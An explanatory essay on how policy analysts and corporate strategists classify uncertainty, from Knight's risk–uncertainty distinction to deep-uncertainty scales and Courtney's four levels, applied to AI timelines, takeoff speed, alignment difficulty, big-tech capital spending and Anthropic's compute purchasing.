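# Levels of uncertainty and the strategic questions about advanced AI

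## What do planners need to know about uncertainty and about the main AI questions?

Planners in governments and companies have to act on questions about advanced artificial intelligence that nobody can yet answer. Some of these questions are much easier to analyse than others. An analyst can estimate how much the largest technology companies will spend on data centres next year, and give a margin of error. A harder question is whether current methods for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, will still work on systems far more capable than the people who build them. It is hard to say what a margin of error would measure in that case.

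Evidence on spending is plentiful. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish their capital expenditure (money put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) every quarter and give investors forecasts for the full year. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $515 billion for the four companies in the first nine months of 2026 and put their full-year guidance at $720–740 billion. In January that guidance was a little over $640 billion, so the companies raised their plans by about $80–100 billion within the year. For 2027, Amazon and Google have promised large increases without naming a figure, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

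Outside forecasters give similar figures. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item on a research note from the investment bank Jefferies, puts the market consensus for the four companies' capital spending in 2027 at $1.04 trillion. According to 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, Goldman Sachs's June forecast has a base case of $1.1 trillion, which assumes that extra investment in AI infrastructure reaches 2–3% of GDP, as it did in the earlier build-outs of railways and car plants. Its high case of $1.4 trillion is based on how much the companies could finance from their own cash and the bond market. Some published totals are higher only because they cover more firms. The figure of over $1.5 trillion in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* covers nine companies, four of them Chinese.

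The alignment question has no such record, because nobody has yet had to supervise a system more capable than its makers in every field. Tests on current models are relevant, but a planner first has to decide how far their results apply to stronger systems, and researchers disagree about that.

### Distributions, medians and intervals

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of a question and gives each one a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 100%. The table below does this for the four companies' capital spending in 2027. Its probabilities are invented but close to the published forecasts. The two right-hand columns, also invented, show the profit an electrical equipment maker would earn from a large or a small new factory.

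| Spending in 2027 | Probability | Profit, large factory | Profit, small factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $800 billion | 10% | −$300 million | $60 million |
| $800 billion to $1 trillion | 40% | $50 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion | 40% | $250 million | $120 million |
| Above $1.3 trillion | 10% | $400 million | $120 million |

The median, here $1 trillion, has half of the probability on either side of it. An 80% interval, here $800 billion to $1.3 trillion, holds 80% of the probability, usually with 10% below it and 10% above it. An analyst who gives this interval sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure falls outside it, so its ends are not the best and worst cases. Two analysts can share a median of $1 trillion and still disagree a good deal, if one gives an interval of $950 billion to $1.05 trillion and the other gives the one in the table.

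Forecasts of dates work the same way. A median of 2035 for an invention means the forecaster thinks it is as likely to arrive by the end of 2035 as to arrive later or never. A yes-or-no question needs only a single probability, so anyone can write "30%" next to the question about alignment methods, but there is no good account of where the 30% came from.

### Expected value and "predict, then act"

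Distributions earn their keep when somebody has to choose. The expected value of a plan is the average of its results, with each result weighted by its probability. For the large factory, in millions of dollars:

(0.1 × −300) + (0.4 × 50) + (0.4 × 250) + (0.1 × 400) = 130

The same sum for the small factory comes to 106, so a manufacturer who goes by expected value builds the large one. Decision analysts call this approach "predict, then act". The planner settles on a forecast, with probabilities, then picks the plan that does best under it. Insurers and airlines use this approach every day, and it is hard to improve on when the forecast is good.

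It depends heavily on the forecast, however. If the manufacturer raises the chance of a slump from 10% to 20%, moving ten percentage points from the second row of the table to the first, the large factory's expected value drops to $95 million and the small one's only to $102 million. The small factory is now the better choice, even though the factories themselves and the median of $1 trillion haven't changed. A reasonable person could hold either estimate. The Jefferies columnist Christopher Wood, as 金融界 reports, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, and the bank's note mentions lenders who are growing wary of AI projects.

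The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France is a standard example of the danger. Most studies of future traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response to the tunnel. The studies greatly overestimated the tunnel's revenue, and twenty years after it opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. More careful calculation with the same model would not have helped, because the model omitted these important factors.

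### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

Some probabilities deserve more trust than others. To explain why, planners still start from a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group because the case is nearly unique.

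The distinction matters in practice because risks with known odds can be pooled. An insurer that covers 100,000 similar houses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, expects about 100 fires. If the fires are independent, it will seldom see fewer than 80 or more than 120, so its costs are fairly steady even though each fire is a disaster for the household. Knight wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He wanted to explain profit, which in his theory rewards people for bearing uncertainty that can't be measured.

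In a later chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight sorted probability judgments into three types. The chance of throwing a six follows from the shape of the die. An insurer has to estimate the chance that a building will burn from records of other buildings, which are never quite alike. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory studies the costs and the market and makes an estimate, but cannot look up how often such estimates turn out wrong, because too few past decisions resemble this one. The manufacturer still has a feeling for how far to trust the estimate, and acts on that feeling as much as on the estimate itself. Knight treated the difference between fire insurance and the factory as a matter of degree, because no group of cases is perfectly uniform and hardly any decision lacks all basis for comparison.

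The spending forecast belongs somewhere in the middle of this range. Analysts can compare several years of company guidance with results, and Goldman Sachs could at least use railways and cars as historical comparisons. The alignment question is more uncertain than the factory example.

Knight thought that sensible people rarely treat a gamble in isolation, because a life contains many gambles whose gains and losses partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. Some researchers fear that a failure to align very capable AI systems would be irreparable. If they are right, later gains could not offset the loss. Expected value can still rank the options in such a case, but one reason for relying on it, that results average out over many gambles, no longer applies.

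Defenders of subjective probability deny that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty exists. Policy analysts have since replaced his two categories with graded scales that run from near-certainty to ignorance.

### Uncertainty that research can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Before acting, planners will want to know whether it would help to wait and study the question further. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) separates two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, so research may reduce it. Variability uncertainty comes from variation in what is being studied, and may remain however much research is done. For example, a thousand test throws would provide strong evidence about whether a die is loaded, which is an epistemic question, but the next throw of a fair die would still be unpredictable.

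Most real questions involve both missing knowledge and variability. At the end of September 2026, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, according to Fitzgerald. An outsider who learned when those payments fall due could narrow a forecast of next year's spending, but couldn't learn from the contracts whether a financial panic will break out in the spring. Walker and colleagues count such swings in society and the economy as variability, along with the randomness of nature and of human behaviour. They also include technological surprise, which seems debatable. The date of a breakthrough depends partly on facts about what works, which researchers could in principle discover earlier, even if the breakthrough looks random from outside. They acknowledge that the boundary between missing knowledge and variability is often a matter of convenience and judgement.

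Uncertainty about alignment methods is largely epistemic, because people could find out whether a particular kind of training produces a system that behaves well. But the decisive experiment may require the very system whose safety is in doubt, in which case doing the research means taking the risk. Walker and colleagues also point out that new knowledge about a complex process can increase uncertainty by exposing complications that nobody had suspected. A planner who funds five years of study should be prepared to end with a wider range of possible answers than at the start, though the wider range will probably better reflect how much is unknown.

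### Three questions about advanced AI

As of late 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These tasks are checkable and mostly related to software. But performance is uneven. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Three questions about what comes next matter most to planners.

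**AI timelines** are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability or have a stated effect on the world. The exact milestone matters because forecasters who seem to disagree about a date sometimes have different milestones in mind. AI that matches the best human researchers and AI that has taken over most paid work, for example, could arrive many years apart. Timelines mostly affect the order in which planners should do things. A government that expects a milestone in three years has to rely on roughly the laws, agencies and trained staff it already has. If it had thirty years, it could train a generation of inspectors and let the science mature before writing detailed rules. A research programme that needs fifteen years to produce results is worth funding as preparation for a milestone only if there is a fair chance that the milestone is at least fifteen years away.

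**Takeoff speed** is how fast AI capability grows once AI systems do most of the research that improves them. Better systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. This feedback loop could speed up progress, but discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need computer chips, which take time to make. Depending on the balance, progress could accelerate sharply within months or continue at about its present pace. Planners have to decide whether safeguards must be in place beforehand. If growth takes a decade, regulators can watch for trouble and respond to it, as they have done with cars and medicines. If it takes a few months, a law that needs two years to pass comes too late, and a company or country with a small early lead might end up with a very large one.

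**Alignment difficulty** is how much work, and what kind, it takes to make highly capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Steadily refining current training methods may be enough. It may instead require a scientific understanding of these systems that nobody has yet, in which case more work on current methods would help little. The kind of work therefore matters to planners as much as the amount. Decisions about how much to spend on safety research and which research to fund depend on the answer. So does the much more contentious decision whether to delay developing or releasing more capable systems until the methods are ready.

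The answers also depend on one another, so a planner who multiplies separate forecasts together will get the wrong joint probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to early arrival and a 30% chance to a fast takeoff. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 9%. But if software improvements turn out to be easy, capable AI would tend both to arrive sooner and to improve faster afterwards. If early arrival raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 60%, the chance of both doubles to 18%. Alignment researchers would have the least time if both happened, however much work alignment turns out to need.

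## What levels of uncertainty do policy analysts distinguish?

Policy analysts usually work from a model, which may be a computer program that simulates traffic or a diagram of what causes what. By the early 2000s, each field that advised governments had its own terms for the ways a model can fall short, and the same term often meant different things in different fields. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker and colleagues tried to merge these vocabularies. They defined uncertainty as anything short of knowing a system well enough to predict it exactly, and they described it along three dimensions. The location of an uncertainty is the part of the model it affects. Its level is where it falls between complete knowledge and total ignorance. Its nature is whether it comes from missing knowledge, variability or both, as explained earlier.

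Two uncertainties can have the same nature but quite different levels. Birth weights in Washington, D.C., vary from baby to baby, but hospital records would give the spread for the year 2000 almost exactly. Anyone predicting in 2000 what the spread would be in 2020 faced the same variability with much less evidence.

### The five locations

The context is the choice of which question to ask and which parts of the world to include. Analysts who get this choice wrong may solve the wrong problem very precisely. Walker and colleagues mention a common complaint that experts frame problems to suit their own values or the tools they have.

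Uncertainty about the model is mostly structural. Analysts may not know which causes matter or how they combine, so several models could be plausible, or none could be adequate. Some uncertainty is also technical and comes from software bugs and faulty hardware, such as an early version of the Pentium processor that made errors in some arithmetic.

Inputs are the data that describe the system today, together with the outside forces that will change it, such as economic growth or new technology. Parameters are the constants inside the model. Some are exact, like π, but analysts must estimate many others by calibrating the model, which means adjusting the constants until its results match past observations. A model with many adjustable constants can match past data closely and still predict badly, because those data contain too little information to determine all the constants.

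The last location is the outcomes, where the uncertainty from the other four accumulates. Analysts could measure the total error if they knew the true values, but they mostly use policy models for situations that do not exist yet.

### From determinism to total ignorance

Policy analysts describe uncertainty on a scale that runs from determinism to total ignorance, with three levels in between. Determinism is exact knowledge of everything relevant, which nobody ever has.

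**Statistical uncertainty** is uncertainty that a probability distribution describes adequately. This requires a model that describes reasonably well how things work, and data that represent the circumstances in which people will use the model. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, gives an example from New York's fire department in the early 1970s. Analysts used alarms from 1967–69 to predict what share of the calls from each street alarm box in the Bronx would be fires in buildings. For two boxes about three blocks apart on the same street, they predicted less than 0.5% and almost 32%. In 1970 both boxes produced about the same number of alarms, but the first had no building fires and the second had 25, so the department could safely send fewer crews to the first. Walker adds that the method worked because the pattern of alarms held steady from year to year.

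**Scenario uncertainty** begins when analysts can still list a range of outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to give the outcomes reliable probabilities. Instead of a continuous distribution, they have a handful of separate possibilities and must choose which ones to study. For example, an analyst can describe a 2035 in which AI is lightly regulated, one in which the largest systems need licences, and one in which some of those systems are banned outright. But there is no theory of politics from which to estimate how often a situation like today's leads to each.

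With **recognised ignorance**, analysts know neither how the system works nor its statistical properties, and they have only a weak scientific basis for writing scenarios, so even the list of scenarios is doubtful. Walker and colleagues divide this level into reducible ignorance, where further research could lead to a better understanding, and irreducible ignorance (also called indeterminacy), where no research could supply the essential relationships.

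It may be hard to tell reducible from irreducible ignorance in advance. Europeans in the fourteenth century had no way to find out what was killing them, and medicine identified the bubonic plague only much later. Vis and van der Veen (2025), in *Uncertainty and political elites' behavior*, use this case to argue that knowledge can be obtainable in principle but out of reach for anyone who has to decide now. Whether a planner can reduce their ignorance therefore depends partly on how soon they must decide.

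Total ignorance is the most extreme level, where people do not know that they do not know. The chemists who introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants around 1930 had no reason to ask about the ozone layer, and nobody raised the danger until the 1970s. Planners can't assign their own questions to this level, because noticing the gap moves the question to recognised ignorance.

Walker and colleagues drew up a matrix to record these uncertainties, with a row for each location and columns for level and nature. A row can have entries in several columns, since one part of an input may have statistical uncertainty and another part scenario uncertainty. They warned that a completed matrix describes an issue only at one point in time. They did not test the matrix on real cases in the paper.

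### The criticism of 2006 and the reply

Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, approved of the attention to the location of uncertainty but criticised most of the rest. They doubted that the levels lie on a single scale. Certainty is a state of confidence, since someone who feels certain can be wrong. Unrecognised ignorance is different, because an analyst who has overlooked the decisive factor may feel just as sure as one who has overlooked nothing.

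They also thought that the scheme left out useful ways of describing uncertainty without probabilities. For instance, an engineer may know that the load on a bridge will never exceed a certain weight but have no idea how likely smaller loads are. A probability distribution also doesn't always show how much evidence supports it. A reader usually can't tell whether an analyst fitted a curve to ten observations or ten thousand.

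Norton and colleagues' other criticisms were practical. Uncertainties in different parts of a model can amplify one another, so an analyst who lists them separately may badly misjudge the total. They complained that the scheme did not connect its classes to any method of analysis. It also took the modeller's point of view, they said, and so left out what happens before and after the modelling, when officials turn broad goals into measurable criteria and weigh the results against each other.

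Six of the seven original authors replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Response to “To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined”*, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) agreed that interactions matter and that analysts have to study them. But they said their framework was for identifying and communicating uncertainty, which comes before working out its effects. The Dutch environmental assessment agency had by then built the framework into a guidance system with a checklist and a set of methods. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues also denied that they had left out important sources of uncertainty. They argued that turning a broad goal into numbers involves an assumption about the structure of the model, so the framework already covers it.

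They conceded more to the criticism that the levels were vague. They had kept the definitions broad so that different disciplines could accept them, and they admitted that this made the framework hard to apply consistently. When researchers used it to ask experts about the risks of genetically modified crops, the answers varied widely, and it was hard to tell whether the experts disagreed about the crops or about what the levels meant. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues suggested asking experts to justify their answers, which would help somewhat.

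That seems a serious weakness in a scheme meant to improve communication. It applies to AI as well, since two researchers may put a question on different levels even when they hold the same view of the evidence. The objection about confidence is easier to answer. Boschetti, in *A graphical representation of uncertainty in complex decision making*, plots how uncertain people are on one axis and how aware they are of it on the other. Total ignorance then combines high uncertainty with low awareness, rather than being the last step on a line. The plot can also show what people know without realising it, such as knowledge that one member of a team has never shared with the others.

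### Later scales with numbered levels

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, reviewed the variants of the 2003 framework and proposed a revised one. Its levels depend on what an analyst can do with the possibilities. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, summarise them as follows:

- At level 1, analysts admit that they are not certain but do not measure the uncertainty. They might change one parameter slightly to see whether the result moves.
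- At level 2, "shallow uncertainty", they can list the possibilities and give each a probability, which may be subjective.
- At level 3, "medium uncertainty", they can rank the possibilities by likelihood but can't say how much likelier one is than another.
- At level 4, "deep uncertainty", they can list the possibilities but are unable or unwilling to rank them.
- At level 5, "recognised ignorance", they can't list the possibilities and accept that they may be surprised.

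These tests are much easier to apply than the 2003 definitions. An analyst who considers licensing more likely than a ban, but can't say whether it is twice or ten times as likely, is plainly on level 3. But the level now depends partly on the analyst. Anyone willing to state a probability puts the question on level 2, whereas statistical uncertainty in the 2003 sense also requires a trustworthy model and trustworthy data. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, keeps the five levels and adds that a question can also be on level 4 because the decision makers disagree about the ranking, even if each of them has one.

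By 2019, specialists in planning under deep uncertainty were using a scale of four levels, with no separate place for ranked futures. Level 1 covers short-term matters in which the past is a good guide, such as the post or rubbish collection. Level 2 covers anything to which analysts can assign probabilities. At level 3 there is a limited set of plausible futures without probabilities. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, and it has two parts. In 4a, people can still place bounds around the future, but it contains many plausible versions. In 4b, they know only that they do not know. (The corporate strategist Hugh Courtney also has four levels, with different definitions.)

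The 2019 scale applies each level to four parts of a problem: the external forces, the model of the system, the outcomes, and the weights that the people affected put on those outcomes. The five locations in the 2003 scheme did not include these weights and described only the modeller's uncertainty. Adding them partly answers the complaint that the original scheme neglected decision makers. For example, two ministries could both accept a forecast that AI will eliminate jobs and make public services cheaper, but disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

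### Grids instead of a single line

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, puts disagreement of this sort in its own category. Stirling distinguishes four categories by whether knowledge of the probabilities, the possible outcomes, both or neither is problematic. In "risk", neither is problematic. In "uncertainty", people know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for their probabilities. In "ambiguity", the probabilities cause little trouble, but people dispute which outcomes matter or how to describe them. In "ignorance", both are problematic.

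Ambiguity can remain after an event has happened. Once a company has replaced its call centre with AI, nobody needs to estimate how likely the change is, but managers, customers and former staff may still disagree about whether it was a success.

Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, use three levels (known probabilities, unknown probabilities, and not knowing what one does not know) and divide each by whether the people involved share core values, so disagreement about values can accompany any level. This separates facts from values slightly differently from Stirling's grid, which puts contested outcomes with poorly known probabilities under ignorance, along with true surprises. A planner might want to keep those two apart.

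Vis and van der Veen rate missing knowledge and variability on separate axes, each as low, medium or high, and call a question radically uncertain if either rating is high. They object that a single scale lumps the two together, so that forgetting the name of a capital city and not knowing where a roulette ball will land can end up on the same level. In April 2020, for example, British government advisers had little evidence on how far children spread Covid-19. Vis and van der Veen rate missing knowledge in this case as high but variability as only medium, because the answer was a rate that would lie somewhere around an average.

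Their criticism is only partly fair to the 2003 scheme, which already treated the nature of uncertainty as a separate dimension and allowed one uncertainty to be of both kinds. They add a level for each kind. Some of their ratings are also disputable. They count war deaths as highly variable because a few wars kill vastly more people than the rest. But statisticians can fit distributions to such quantities, and when the fit is good, the uncertainty is still statistical.

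### Where deep uncertainty begins

The table aligns five of these scales by what an analyst can say, though some of the matches are approximate. The 2011 column follows Walker's lecture, which used four levels, like the 2019 scale, but put the boundary between levels 3 and 4 in a different place. In the three numbered scales, an asterisk marks the levels labeled deep.

| What the analyst can say | 2003 scale | 2010 scale | 2011 lecture | 2019 scale | Stirling's grid |
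|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are small doubts, not worth measuring | No separate level | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Risk |
| These are the outcomes and their probabilities | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Risk |
| These are the outcomes, in order of likelihood | Scenario uncertainty | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Uncertainty |
| These are a few possible futures, in no order | Scenario uncertainty | Level 4* | Level 3 | Level 3 | Uncertainty |
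| There are many possible futures, in no order | Scenario uncertainty or recognised ignorance | Level 4* | Level 3 | Level 4a* | Uncertainty |
| We know only that we do not know | Recognised ignorance | Level 5 | Level 4* | Level 4b* | Ignorance |
| Nothing, being unaware of the gap | Total ignorance | Off the scale | Off the scale | Off the scale | Ignorance |

Stirling's ambiguity has no row, because it concerns how people judge the outcomes.

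The scales differ most on the fourth row. If analysts have three scenarios for AI regulation in 2035 but can neither rank them nor give them odds, they face deep uncertainty on the 2010 scale but not on the 2019 scale. Walker has co-authored schemes on both sides of this question. *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021) reports that another 2010 version, with Walker as first author, counted both levels 3 and 4 as deep.

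The usual definition of deep uncertainty supports the wider reading. Walker quotes it from a 2003 book by Robert Lempert and others at RAND, a policy research institute. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key parameters "and/or" the value of the outcomes. The "and/or" means that any one of the three is enough. The definition in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* likewise includes cases where the probabilities of a model's inputs are unknown or disputed. Three scenarios without probabilities therefore count as deep uncertainty.

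One argument for the narrower reading is that planners can work with a few well-chosen scenarios. With three futures, for example, they can compare every plan in each and pick one that does acceptably in all of them. But this is safe only if the three futures cover most of what could happen, and Walker points out that analysts can't know what share of the possible futures their scenarios cover. The number of scenarios is also a poor way to tell level 3 from level 4a, since analysts can always write more or merge some. In practice, the difference depends on whether there is good reason to trust the range of scenarios. If there isn't, calling the question "level 3" makes it sound more manageable than it is.

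It is therefore safer to describe the levels in words than by number, and to use "deep uncertainty" according to its definition. Under that definition, scenario uncertainty is already deep, and recognised ignorance is deeper.

### One question about AI on several levels

A government training agency deciding how many programmers to train might ask when AI systems will be able to do a month of software work on their own. It could start from METR's results, described earlier, in which task length rose from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months. That is nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. A working month of 160 hours is a little over two and a half more doublings, so AI would reach it in about October 2027 if this pace continued. The agency's analysts can now look for uncertainty at each location in the 2003 scheme.

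The analysts start with the one important parameter, the doubling time. If it is 3.5 months, the date moves earlier, to August 2027, and if it is 5 months, the date moves later, to December. As long as they trust the curve, they can estimate this spread from the results of successive models, so the uncertainty is statistical.

The inputs have different levels of uncertainty. METR's figure of 27 hours comes from a limited set of tasks, so it has sampling error, which is a statistical uncertainty. The trend also depends on spending on chips, and analysts could turn the published spending forecasts for 2027 into a rough distribution. They can use a scenario to describe a war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan and the effects of that war, but they have no good basis for estimating its probability.

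The structure of the model is more uncertain, because the doublings may not continue. The length of the tasks is now growing by about four and a half hours a month. If it kept growing by that amount each month, AI would not manage a month's work until the spring of 2029. If AI takes over more of the research that improves it, the date could be earlier than October 2027. If the current methods stop producing improvements, it might be decades away. The analysts can list these curves, but they do not understand the causes of progress well enough to say how likely each one is. This is scenario uncertainty, with some recognised ignorance because the true curve may be one that nobody has thought of.

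The analysts are probably most uncertain about the context, and much of that uncertainty is recognised ignorance. METR's tasks have answers that a tester can check, whereas programmers also spend time finding out what a customer wants. Cheaper software might even increase demand for people who can specify and supervise it. The agency may have asked the wrong question, and nobody has a sound list of the jobs that will exist once AI can do a month of software work.

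All of these uncertainties accumulate in the outcome, the number of programmers the country will need. But the deepest uncertainty doesn't always govern the decision. Walker and colleagues note that ignorance may not matter if it concerns a minor component, but that elsewhere it can outweigh all the statistical uncertainty. An agency filling places on a three-month course can mostly go by the current job market. For a four-year degree that starts in 2027, the shape of the curve and the future of the profession matter far more than the exact doubling time. Paying for a better estimate of the doubling time would narrow the range around the October date by a couple of months on either side, but leave the larger doubts unchanged.

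## How does corporate strategy sort uncertainty, and what level do AI firms face?

Companies also use scales of uncertainty, but they apply them to decisions rather than to models. An airline may have no idea what fuel will cost in ten years, but it doesn't need to know that to decide whether to add a flight next summer.

The best-known corporate scale of uncertainty comes from *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (1997), by the McKinsey consultants Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie. The paper argues that executives tend to see the future as either predictable or impossible to predict. Executives who think it predictable put a single forecast into their budget, which hides their doubts. Those who think it impossible to predict follow their instincts, or put off every large decision and cut costs instead. Both groups ignore information, because managers can usually say something useful about the range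 of outcomes.

The scale measures residual uncertainty, which is what remains after the best possible analysis. A company that has never surveyed its customers is uncertain about demand, but a survey might resolve that. Whether a divided parliament will pass a bill next spring would remain uncertain even after such analysis. Managers should therefore do the research before assigning a level.

### Courtney's four levels and their tools

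At **Courtney's level 1**, a clear enough future, a single forecast is precise enough to choose a strategy. For example, a large airline has to respond when a low-cost rival starts flying from one of its hubs. It can find out the rival's costs, its possible routes and how passengers would react to lower fares. Some doubt remains, but too little to change the decision. The usual business tools work here, such as market research and discounted cash flow, which adds up a plan's future income after marking down the later amounts.

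At **Courtney's level 2**, alternate futures, there are a few distinct possible outcomes, and the best strategy depends on which one happens. In late 1995, a bill before the US Congress would have let long-distance telephone companies into local markets. The companies knew roughly what the new rules would be, but not whether or when the bill would pass, so they could not tell when to invest in their networks. Courtney and colleagues recommend building a separate financial model for each outcome, estimating its probability, and then doing the expected-value calculation described earlier for the factory. Game theory helps when the outcome depends on what competitors do, and option valuation estimates how much being able to wait is worth.

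At **Courtney's level 3**, a range of futures, the outcome can fall anywhere between two bounds. For example, a European consumer-goods company considering entering India might be able to estimate from its research only that it would win between 10% and 30% of potential customers. Managers then write at most four or five scenarios, each of which should call for a different strategy. Together, the scenarios should cover the probable range but can leave out remote possibilities.

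At **Courtney's level 4**, true ambiguity, managers can't set bounds on the possible outcomes and may not even be able to list the variables that matter. A company considering an investment in Russia in 1992 faced this level. It could not outline the future property laws, and it did not know whether suppliers would survive or what Russians would buy. A currency default or an assassination could have changed everything. Courtney and colleagues consider this level rare and usually temporary.

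At level 4, analysts can still study similar cases from the past and reason backwards from an investment to the future it would need. In an interview, McKinsey's *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty* (2008), Courtney gives the example of a $10 million laboratory for an untried therapy. Nobody can forecast the return, but an analyst can work out which combinations of success rate, price and years of patent protection would yield 15%, and compare them with the history of drug development. Investors would then know if they were betting on the therapy being the most successful drug launch ever.

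The step from level 2 to level 3 is less convincing than the others. Courtney and colleagues hold that nobody can calculate an expected value at level 3, because there is no complete list of scenarios. But an insurer's claims for next year also lie on a continuum, and insurers routinely calculate their expected value. The company entering India can't do this because it has no evidence about which part of the 10–30% range is likelier. Level 3 matches scenario uncertainty on the policy scales when such evidence is missing, but if the evidence exists, the uncertainty is statistical, however many outcomes there are. Level 2 can also be either scenario or statistical uncertainty, depending on how good the probabilities are. Level 4 is close to recognised ignorance.

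Courtney and colleagues estimated from their consulting experience, without giving a count, that at least half of all strategy problems are at levels 2 or 3, and most of the rest at level 1. In the 2008 interview, during the financial crisis, Courtney put most important decisions at levels 3 and 4. The two statements are compatible, since only a few of a company's many decisions are important. But Courtney also said that the crisis had mainly changed people's perception of risks that already existed, which suggests that managers had been choosing levels that were too low. Neither statement is a measured frequency, so a planner can't use them to guess the level of a new question.

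### Postures and moves

After assigning a level, a company chooses a posture towards the uncertainty. It can try to **shape** the industry, as FedEx did when it introduced overnight delivery. It can **adapt** to whatever happens, like firms that resell other companies' telephone services and compete on price. Or it can **reserve the right to play**, which means investing just enough to join in later. Drug companies did this in the 1990s by buying small biotechnology firms that worked on gene therapy.

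Companies then combine moves that differ in how they pay off:

- A **big bet** brings large gains in some futures and large losses in others.
- An **option** costs little at first and lets the company expand if things go well or withdraw if they don't.
- A **no-regrets move** pays off in every future, as cutting waste usually does.

A telecommunications company in the early 1990s could have made a big bet by spending $1 billion on broadband cable when nobody knew whether people wanted interactive television. Courtney and colleagues preferred a series of trials, each giving the company an option to build more. FedEx had less choice, because leasing ordinary cargo planes would have limited its losses but brought it under restrictive regulations. It bought its own planes and nearly went bankrupt in its first two years.

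Options can be a waste of money at level 4. Oil companies bought several footholds in China about twenty years before the article appeared, without knowing which, if any, would help them expand. Courtney and colleagues advise companies in this position to prefer the cheapest foothold and review every option at least twice a year.

### Anthropic's purchase of computing power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has to order computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the "cone of uncertainty" at a New York Times conference in December 2025. Data centres take one to two years to build, so the company had to decide then how much computing power it would need in 2027. It would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and could go bankrupt if it ordered too much. Revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years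 and was about to end 2025 at $8–10 billion. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei did not know whether the 2026 figure would be $20 billion or $50 billion.

These must be annualised figures, which scale up the latest month or quarter to a full year. In *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors*, a news report of the same talk, Amodei speaks of revenue “a year from now”, which fits the pace at the end of 2026 better than the total for the year. Reported revenue is also too low for $8 billion to be the total for calendar 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and revenue for the first half of that year was only about $1.2 billion. Anthropic would have needed more than $5 billion in the last quarter to reach $8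 billion, but even in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue was only about $4.7 billion.

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion annualised, well above the top of Amodei's range. Amodei had not called the range an 80% interval and was arguing for caution, so this was not a great failure of forecasting. Still, the range proved too narrow within ten months, even though he was the chief executive, knew the accounts, and was stressing how uncertain demand was.

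### What a wrong growth rate costs

In February 2026, Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the danger of ordering computing power based on a growth forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion. If it grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a company that trusted the trend might order computing power costing $1 trillion a year from that date. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, leaving the company $750 billion a year short. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

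This example leaves no room for a profit margin. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei sketches an industry in which $100 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company forecasting $1 trillion of revenue would order about $667 billion of computing power, and could still pay for it if revenue came in a third below the forecast. But over two years, revenue would fall that far short if it grew about eightfold each year instead of tenfold. A margin that would be comfortable in most industries therefore gives little protection to a company that extrapolates growth this fast.

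Patel thought Amodei's caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's own forecasts. Amodei expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, which should be worth trillions of dollars a year. Amodei replied that the technology was more predictable than the revenue. Trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, because medicines still need trials and companies are slow to change how they work. If the AI arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had ordered for the earlier date would go bankrupt even though its forecast of the technology was off by only a year.

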